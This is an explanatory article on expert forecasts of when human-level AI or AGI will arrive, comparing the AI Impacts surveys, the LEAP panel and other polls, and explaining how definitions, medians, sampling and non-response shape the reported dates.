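# When human-level AI could arrive: why experts disagree and how foresight panels record it

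## What is being forecast, and what counts as disagreement

Human-level AI is a loose term for machines that could match people across most of what they can do. A forecast of when such machines will arrive is called a timeline. Timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts, public forecasting websites, projections of computing power, and the heads of AI companies. Officials, investors and laboratories use them to plan. The forecast dates lie many decades apart, partly because people disagree about the future, but much of the gap arises because they are answering different questions.

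As of October 2026, forecasts for human-level AI range from "already" to "never". In a small poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists. Another 3.9% thought that nobody could build it. In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whose definition of AGI includes robotic skill, gave it an even chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* put the even-chance year at 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and at 2098 for the automation of every occupation,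 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 for AI that outdoes top professionals at non-physical work, assuming it arrives before 2100.

### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

The most exact of these targets comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The core of the definition dates from the first round of the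 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The definition is very demanding because it covers every task. If machines fail at one ordinary task, or can do it only at a higher price than a person would charge, HLMI has not arrived.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when that is true of all occupations. Researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two are in principle close to the same event, since a job consists of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ.

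One tempting explanation is that FAOL is about machines actually taking over the jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe it that way: their review for the research organisation RAND, which language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, has FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question rules this out, because the instruction to think of feasibility and ignore adoption stands in the FAOL definition too. (Some respondents may have pictured adoption all the same, as Grace and colleagues concede.)

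The abbreviation HLMI can also refer to different targets, even within one study. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave one group of respondents the AI Impacts definition and another group a definition of "human-level machine intelligence". The second definition sets a much lower bar, requiring machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

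AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outdo people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves the meaning of "most" open. Sarma and colleagues list other definitions, based on pursuing goals independently or on matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Some people use the term without defining it. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that the company's new model GPT-6 Astra might open the AGI era. It is hard to say what evidence would count against a claim like that.

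The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI much more carefully for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of specialists and skilled forecasters. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

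Suppose a company sells a system that does all desk work, from tax returns to physics papers, better than nearly any professional and for less money. The system has no hands, so it cannot do physical work such as mending a pipe. Has human-level AI arrived?

| Target | What must be true | Verdict on the desk-work system |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Fails, because plumbing is a task |
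| FAOL, AI Impacts surveys | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Fails, because plumber is an occupation |
| HLMI, lower bar in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | Unclear: it fails if a tenth or more of those tasks are physical |
| AGI, LEAP | Top-level performance at non-physical work, within a cost limit | Passes |
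| AGI, Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotic ability | Fails on robotics |
| AGI, Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | Passes |

A forecaster who expects this system in 2032 and competent robot plumbers in 2060 would give LEAP a date near 2032 and AI Impacts a date no earlier than 2060, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases. Cost can also produce different results. If the system costs three times as much as the people it replaces, it still meets LEAP's standard but fails the AI Impacts standard, even on desk work.

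The definitions also don't form a clear order from easiest to hardest. 80,000 Hours objects that the Metaculus definition is too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too loose, because it leaves out carrying out long projects and having new scientific ideas. On this view, a model could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The desk-work system could do those jobs but would fail the Metaculus test, so neither test is strictly harder than the other.

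### A capability, its use and its effects

Even forecasters who agree on a definition may have different moments in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and ordinary work. Finally, it begins to affect productivity, employment or national security on a large scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects.

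A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be right if the capability takes about fifteen years to work its way through firms, laws and habits. There is some historical support for lags of that length. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

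Sarma and colleagues give reasons why the comparison with electricity is limited: software reaches customers through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. Someone persuaded by these points may believe that AGI in 2030 would transform employment by 2035. That person really does disagree with the economist, but about the length of the lag, which better evidence about when AGI will exist would not settle.

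The studies ask about different stages of development. When AI Impacts asked about single tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. FAOL requires only that the machines could be built. Both conditions could be met before anyone has built such a system. LEAP's definition requires a system to be on sale, and LEAP asked its panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which adds the time needed to persuade them.

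Other work forecasts economic effects directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, how AI would affect the US economy. According to Chivers's summary of the results, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), the experts expected significant advances in capability by 2030 and linked growth at rates not seen since the Second World War to the fastest scenarios. A forecaster can therefore have a short timeline for AI capabilities without predicting an economic boom.

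### Reading a timeline

A careful forecaster gives a curve rather than a single date. The curve, P(t), is the chance, in her view, that the event will have happened by the end of year t, so it never falls as t gets later. Her 10% year is the year in which P(t) reaches 0.1, and her median and 90% years are those in which it reaches 0.5 and 0.9. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for these three years. It asks the other half for the chance of the event within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

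Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 round in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* AI Impacts had asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2073. Each median was calculated separately, so no single respondent may have given all three answers. A 90% chance of HLMI by 2073 leaves a 10% chance that it takes longer.

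The median of 2043 means that experts see even odds of HLMI arriving by then, not that they predict it will arrive that year. A forecaster who gives 2043 as the median should see about a 50% chance of reaching 2044 without HLMI. The cumulative probability rises 40 percentage points between 2028 and 2043, a little under 3 points a year, and another 40 points between 2043 and 2073, about 1.3 points a year. The chance that HLMI arrives in 2043 itself is therefore something like 2%.

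For this reason Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to its median year. His own summary, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, is a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which is clumsier than a single date but much more informative.

A median can also be conditional. The HLMI answers are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), so the year with an even chance is later. This calculation is rough because it treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs, but 2050 is still too early to quote as the panel's unconditional median.

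Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, illustrate what a median leaves out. Both give 2045 as their median year for HLMI.

- Ruth's 10% year is 2029 and her 90% year is 2110. She thinks that present methods may turn out to be nearly enough, or may lack something that will take generations to find.
- Omar's 10% year is 2040 and his 90% year is 2052. He trusts a steady trend and thinks he knows roughly where it leads.

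A newspaper would print the same date for both Ruth and Omar, but their forecasts differ for a ministry deciding whether it needs a plan by 2030. Ruth puts the chance of HLMI by then at a little over one in ten, while Omar puts it close to zero. They disagree just as much about 2070. If HLMI still hadn't arrived, Ruth wouldn't be surprised, but Omar would have to admit that he had misunderstood something basic.

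### Uncertainty, disagreement and different questions

Ruth's 10% and 90% years are 81 years apart. That gap reflects her own uncertainty rather than disagreement with other forecasters. If a thousand forecasters all submitted the same curve as Ruth, they would agree completely, but a reporter could still truthfully write that experts think HLMI may come in 2029 or not until 2110.

Experts disagree in the strict sense when they answer the same question differently, and they often do. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but Adamczewski's presentation of the raw data puts the 15th percentile at 4% and the 85th at 75%. LEAP's experts were similarly split over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave a probability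 of 81% and another quarter only 30%. Different definitions cannot explain much of this spread, since everyone answering a question read the same words, though people can interpret the same words differently.

Forecasts can differ because the questions differ, even when the forecasters hold the same views. AI Impacts gives variant wordings to random subsets of its respondents, so the subsets should hold much the same views on average, and a large gap between their answers must come from the question. Most comparisons in the news lack this safeguard. The Metaculus figure of 2033 and the AI Impacts figure of 2042 come from different people, who used different definitions and answered more than a year apart, so the gap between the figures can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

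The three can be hard to keep apart. Adamczewski, who aimed to show uncertainty and disagreement separately, reports that the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. Much of that range is surely disagreement among experts, as he calls it, but some of it reflects which question each respondent was asked, because he pooled answers about tasks with answers about occupations.

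The band around the published curve is thinner for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 survey because the later one had about four times as many respondents, not because opinions had converged. Grace and colleagues warn against reading the thinner band as growing agreement, since it shows how precisely they measured the average view.

AI researchers may not know how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

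## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers about human-level machines go back more than fifty years. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all thought it would take at least 20 years, with answers split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year prediction proved wrong in the early 1990s, and the 50-year prediction proved wrong in the early 2020s by any of the stricter definitions in use today.

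Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a larger survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published in 2016. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The median year for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2040 among the AGI conference group and 2050 among the most-cited authors, so enthusiasm for the subject made less difference than one might expect.

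Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a harder target, machines that could do every task. The first AI Impacts survey produced a date of 2061, ten or twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but because the definitions differed, experts had not necessarily become more pessimistic.

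The earlier survey also had a sampling problem, because about two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose members had chosen to attend meetings on roughly the questionnaire's topic.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts lists leading AI publication venues and writes to every author whose address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the list was two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The wording of the questions has hardly changed since 2016, so it cannot explain a change in the forecast dates.

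| Round | Venues | People analysed | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

To get the dates in the table, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates are therefore not the answers of a typical respondent. They also leave out the much later FAOL answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that this omission biases the headline date.

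Portfolio sums up the series as a fall from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. It barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although 65% of the 2016 respondents had said that progress was faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Then it moved 12 years earlier in little more than one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, which is the natural explanation, but AI Impacts also changed whom it asked.

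Accounts of the 2022 round differ by a year on the forecast date. AI Impacts' first report of that round put it 37 years from 2022, in 2059. A year later, Grace and colleagues described the new date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060, and Sarma and colleagues repeat that figure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also gives 2060. The difference probably comes from rounding, since a date read off an averaged curve need not fall on a whole year, or from a small change in the calculation. It is much smaller than the other uncertainties in these numbers.

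For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Nearly a quarter of the replies, in other words, came from people who should not have been on the list. That is a reminder of how rough the business of matching authors to addresses is, though removing them afterwards does no harm to the results. (AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is odd, as its own survey of the year before had 2,778 respondents.)

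The 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so a researcher who spent 2023 on an unpublished model may not have been invited. Researchers at these companies also see new systems months before anyone else. If they expect HLMI earlier than academics do, a complete sample would have given a date earlier than 2042, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

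### Changed minds or different people

AI Impacts sends its survey to researchers who have published recently, so each round reaches a different set of people. This makes a change in the median forecast hard to interpret. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, who all expect HLMI in 2060. Seven years later they haven't changed their minds, but 300 newcomers have joined who all expect it in 2040. The median in a new survey would be 20 years earlier, and a newspaper might wrongly report that experts had revised their forecasts.

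In the 2016 round, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The 44-year gap between the continents is more than twice the change in the overall forecast since 2016. A rise in the share of respondents who studied in Asia could therefore make the overall forecast earlier without anyone changing their mind.

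(Where people took their first degree is only a stand-in for where they come from, and many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere.)

Seniority and citation counts, by contrast, did not predict when a respondent to the 2016 survey expected human-level AI. If the most experienced researchers had clustered around one decade, that would be some reason to trust that decade more than the others.

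Forecasts can differ between surveys because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers responded. Surveying the same people again helps separate the two. In late 2019, for the study published as *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues recontacted respondents from the 2016 survey, and 49 of them gave a second forecast. The group's 50% year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away in 2016 to 57 years away in 2019.

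That shift could be due to chance, though not to newcomers, since the group had none. With 49 people, a few large revisions can move the group's date by a decade, and Zhang and colleagues found that the change was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that this group had not moved towards earlier dates by 2019, which fits the small change in the AI Impacts date between 2016 and 2022.

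Zhang and colleagues also surveyed first-time respondents, whose 50% year was 2060. That date is for the study's less demanding definition of HLMI, so comparing it with 2076 does not show that the new respondents were more optimistic. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 study reworded or altered many of the original questions, so its results are not fully comparable with the rest of the series.

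Surveying the same people again also measures how steady each person's answer is. If someone says 2040 in one survey and 2090 in the next, and can't point to anything that changed her mind, then part of her answer was a guess made on the day. Surveying new people can't reveal this, because random swings in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

But repeat samples don't fully represent the field, because people who answer a long questionnaire twice are unusually willing to take part in surveys, and a panel recruited in 2016 contains nobody who entered the field later. Ideally, a survey would follow one group and also recruit new people. No group was followed from 2022 to 2023, so nobody can say how much of the 12-year jump came from researchers changing their minds.

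### Scaling, and whether AGI exists already

Other polls leave out the arrival date of human-level AI or treat it as one question among many. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

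The AAAI result doesn't give a date for human-level AI, though people often quote it as evidence for long timelines. A researcher can believe that bigger versions of today's systems will fall short and also that somebody will find the missing idea by 2035. The result is compatible with a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042, which leaves plenty of time for new methods.

It is also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), giving a model more computing time when it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. A researcher who regards all four as scaling and another who regards only the first as scaling, and the rest as new ideas, could expect the same future and still give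 AAAI opposite answers.

The Cybernews poll ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views. The views are consistent if you think a breakthrough is close, so here too you can infer little about when people expect AGI from their opinions about methods.

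Some of the other answers are harder to reconcile. Twenty-three people said that AGI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient for it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists but did not say that current methods are sufficient. They may have chosen the softer option, that current methods "might" suffice, or they may have answered in a hurry.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the 22.3% as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition of AGI. That is probably right, even though Cybernews supplied a definition. It requires "a wide range" of tasks, including some outside the system's original training, and two people who know a model equally well can disagree about whether its range is wide enough.

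If the 103 participants were a random sample of all AI researchers, the 95% margin of error on 22.3% would be about 8 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. That margin accounts only for random sampling error. The participants had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a very broad criterion. Without a list of everyone invited and a count of those who declined, readers can't tell whom the participants represent. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI may also be more likely to answer a news outlet's questions about it.

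The result still spread widely. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which appears to cover the same poll, Sandle (2026) suggests that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. That may well be true, but the AI Impacts surveys are much better evidence for it because they included more than ten times as many people and had a known list of invitations. The poll establishes that some published researchers think AGI has arrived, but it can't establish that a fifth of the field thinks so.

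### Who replies

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not take part. A low response rate does not bias a survey by itself, though critics of the series often cite only that. Answers from a random tenth of the field would be nearly as good as answers from everyone. The results become biased when people's chance of replying depends on what they would have said.

For averages, there is a simple formula. Let y be a researcher's answer, p the chance that this researcher replies, and p̄ the average of p across everyone invited. Then, roughly,

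average answer of those who reply − average answer of everyone = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where Cov(p, y), the covariance, measures how far p and y rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, it is zero and there is no bias, however few people reply. If they are related, a smaller p̄ makes the bias larger.

Suppose AI Impacts surveys 20,000 researchers, half of whom expect HLMI before 2040. If 12% of that half reply and 8% of the others do, the overall response rate is 10%, as in the latest round. AI Impacts would receive 1,200 replies from the first group and 800 from the second, and it would report that 60% of researchers expect HLMI before 2040 when the true share is 50%. For the reported share to reach 75%, the first group would have to reply at three times the rate of the second.

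AI Impacts has done much to keep such differences small. According to its *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method using the 2023 round, the invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders, and paid respondents, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It compares its 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median of 26% but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger recent survey of AI researchers, which recruited in a similar way, had a response rate of 4%.

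Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the HLMI question because AI Impacts randomly assigns people to different questions, which critics have sometimes mistaken for skipping. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. So if opinion affects who takes part, it must do so mostly before people have seen much of the survey.

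To find out which groups were underrepresented, AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the researchers, so this can't shift the results much. People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier than the rest, so correcting for this would make the survey's date somewhat earlier. Both gaps are far smaller than the threefold difference in the example above.

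Non-respondents' opinions are harder to check than their degrees. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll in which roughly 10% of non-respondents had not taken part for reasons related to their views. If that guess is right, these people made up about 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. In the worst case, all of them expect a later date than the median respondent does, and the true median would lie at about the 55th percentile of the answers received instead of the 50th. This bias would move the median date later than 2047, but not as far as 2100.

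Many critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, which would inflate the survey's figures for the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. In the check it relies on most, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of that chance was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents called these impacts a particular interest of theirs, so safety researchers cannot have dominated the survey.

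This is a good answer to the critics of the risk figures, but it doesn't apply to the dates. An invitation to a survey about "the future of AI progress" might appeal most to people excited about progress, whether or not they worry about it, and testing whether worried researchers are overrepresented would not detect that. These checks also come from the 2023 round, and the response rate has since fallen by a third, so any link between opinion and taking part could now distort the results more.

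### What expertise is worth, and for how long

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would give only the opinions of people trained to build systems and run experiments. From that training they learn a lot about why a particular model fails at a particular task, but hardly anything about how much investors will spend on chips in 2035. A typical respondent spends about 15 minutes on the survey, which covers many topics besides HLMI. The answers also change a great deal with the wording of the question, which suggests that respondents are not reporting a well-worked-out view.

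Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates". She considers them useful because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than unstated ones. That seems right, and it is a reason to consult the surveys, though not to treat the forecast of 2042 as a measurement.

Recent results suggest that knowing about AI helps with short-term forecasts. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over about 18 months up to October 2026. AI experts underestimated progress, but they did better than the general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on geopolitical questions. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. Todd was also scoring his own forecasts, which he found had underestimated progress, and 18 months of results are weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for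 the 2040s. A researcher may be good at predicting what next year's models can do but no better than anyone else at predicting when AI will manage the last, hardest tasks that HLMI requires.

The latest answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio notes the delay but doubts that it makes the results less important. That may be fair for the risk questions, but the delay does matter for the dates, because the forecast year had moved by five years in the 14 months before December 2024 and by 12 years in the interval before that. If Todd is right that experts at the time underestimated what was coming, the same people would probably give an earlier year today, though no one knows how much earlier. The 2042 date is best quoted as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

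## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

AI Impacts surveys a different set of people in each round, so its results can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. LEAP, a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, can track such changes because it questions the same people repeatedly. The institute has also had people who disagreed about AI argue for weeks to find out whether discussion would bring their forecasts closer.

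### The members of LEAP

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: heavily cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-governmental organisations. They looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel's answers therefore give a fair idea of the advice governments hear, but prominent experts aren't necessarily skilled forecasters. The panel also isn't a random sample, so its answers can't be generalised to a whole field with a margin of error.

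Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the AI experts who answered LEAP's second survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 respondents were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. This mix matters less than one might expect, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys, or "waves".

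The institute sends out a new wave of questions about once a month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, compared with about 15 minutes for a typical AI Impacts respondent. Members also give written reasons for their forecasts.

Two other groups answer the same questions. One is about 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The other is about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom were keen participants in earlier studies. The institute weights this group's answers to match the US population.

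Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they forecast well but don't specialize in AI. In the early waves they mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress, and the public expected less still. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower figures.

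### LEAP's date for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, members estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, if it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in two ways in the post that reports the results. The main text uses the definition already described, a system on sale that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. It measures systems against how well people performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if workers become more productive. In a footnote, however, the institute dates AGI to the first year that a commercial system beats the top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

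The footnote's definition is stricter about performance, since the machine must beat the best performer rather than someone at the 90th percentile. But it is looser on cost, which it doesn't limit, and on breadth, since a system could fail at an entire occupation and still qualify. The main text presents its version as the definition behind the question, so that is the one to quote with the results.

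The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Letting the panel decide when AGI has arrived gets around the lack of an agreed test, but it means forecasters must predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. A forecaster who thinks a system meeting the definition will go on sale in 2045 still has to guess how long her colleagues will take to acknowledge it. If she thinks it will happen in 2065, she has to imagine the opinions of a panel from which most of today's members will have retired.

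LEAP's forecast of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though AI Impacts asked about HLMI, a more demanding target that should take longer to reach. LEAP's members also answered 16 months later, after researchers' dates had been getting earlier for several years, which is another reason to expect an earlier date from LEAP.

In the first three waves, LEAP's computer scientists gave much the same forecasts as its other panelists, so the difference between the projects' forecasts probably doesn't arise because economists and policy specialists know less about what AI can do. Part of it may come from the time needed to persuade a majority, or from the way each project combines its answers. Famous people who spend 44 minutes on a survey may also be more cautious than ordinary authors who spend 15. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

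In Wave 8, members also forecast a nearer milestone, based on the "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation, measures for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Members forecast the year by which there would be a 50% chance that a model could complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

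So the median expert's date for dependable software work lasting a full working day comes 20 years before the median date for AGI. For superforecasters the interval is 19 years. Someone who expects AGI soon after the software milestone may agree with LEAP about the next few years and disagree completely about what follows. (The two questions differ in their conditions, so the intervals are approximate.)

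Murphy and colleagues note that the heads of the leading AI companies have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the panel rejects such dates. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, though *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes whether the experts were asked for that probability.

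The published highlights of the next two waves contain no new date for AGI. In Wave 9, members forecast harms under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030, a slow one and a rapid one in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario, and a 10% chance in the rapid one, of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

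Wave 10 did the same for benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid. People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can answer such questions without first agreeing on a date, and may find that they expect similar consequences.

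### The same question nine months later

LEAP has not yet repeated its AGI question, but in Wave 8 it repeated a first-wave question about how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. Members answer using the Technological Richter Scale, which the American statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10, of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

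Each member divides 100% probability among the levels. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives that member's expected level. For example, a member who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 9 has an expected level of 8, even though she gave level 8 a probability of 0%.

For people who answered both times, the group averages were:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
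|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Murphy and colleagues reported that experts in the first wave gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 32% on average. In the later wave the average was 35%, a small change. Respondents' choices of the most likely level changed more. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from "decade" to "century".

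Individual answers were less stable than the averages suggest. The institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A point is a large difference on this scale, since it separates electricity from agriculture. If the shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, about 40 people raised their answers by that much and about 29 lowered theirs. On those counts alone, chance could easily account for the difference.

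Some of the people who changed their answers will have had good reasons, while others probably just read the scale differently the second time. The scale's examples don't make it easier to interpret. Murphy and colleagues illustrate a technology of the millennium with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, which is hard to rank as equal to agriculture.

The 264 people are also only about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters on LEAP's original lists, and those who stayed may not be typical. Even so, the result shows that members of the same group came to expect more from AI over these nine months, whereas the AI Impacts series leaves open whether the same people changed their views. The shift was much smaller than the differences between members.

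### How far the members disagree

The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

If a government adviser spoke to one expert from each end of the range, one would say the event was very likely and the other would say it was rather unlikely, and neither answer would match the middle estimate of 60%.

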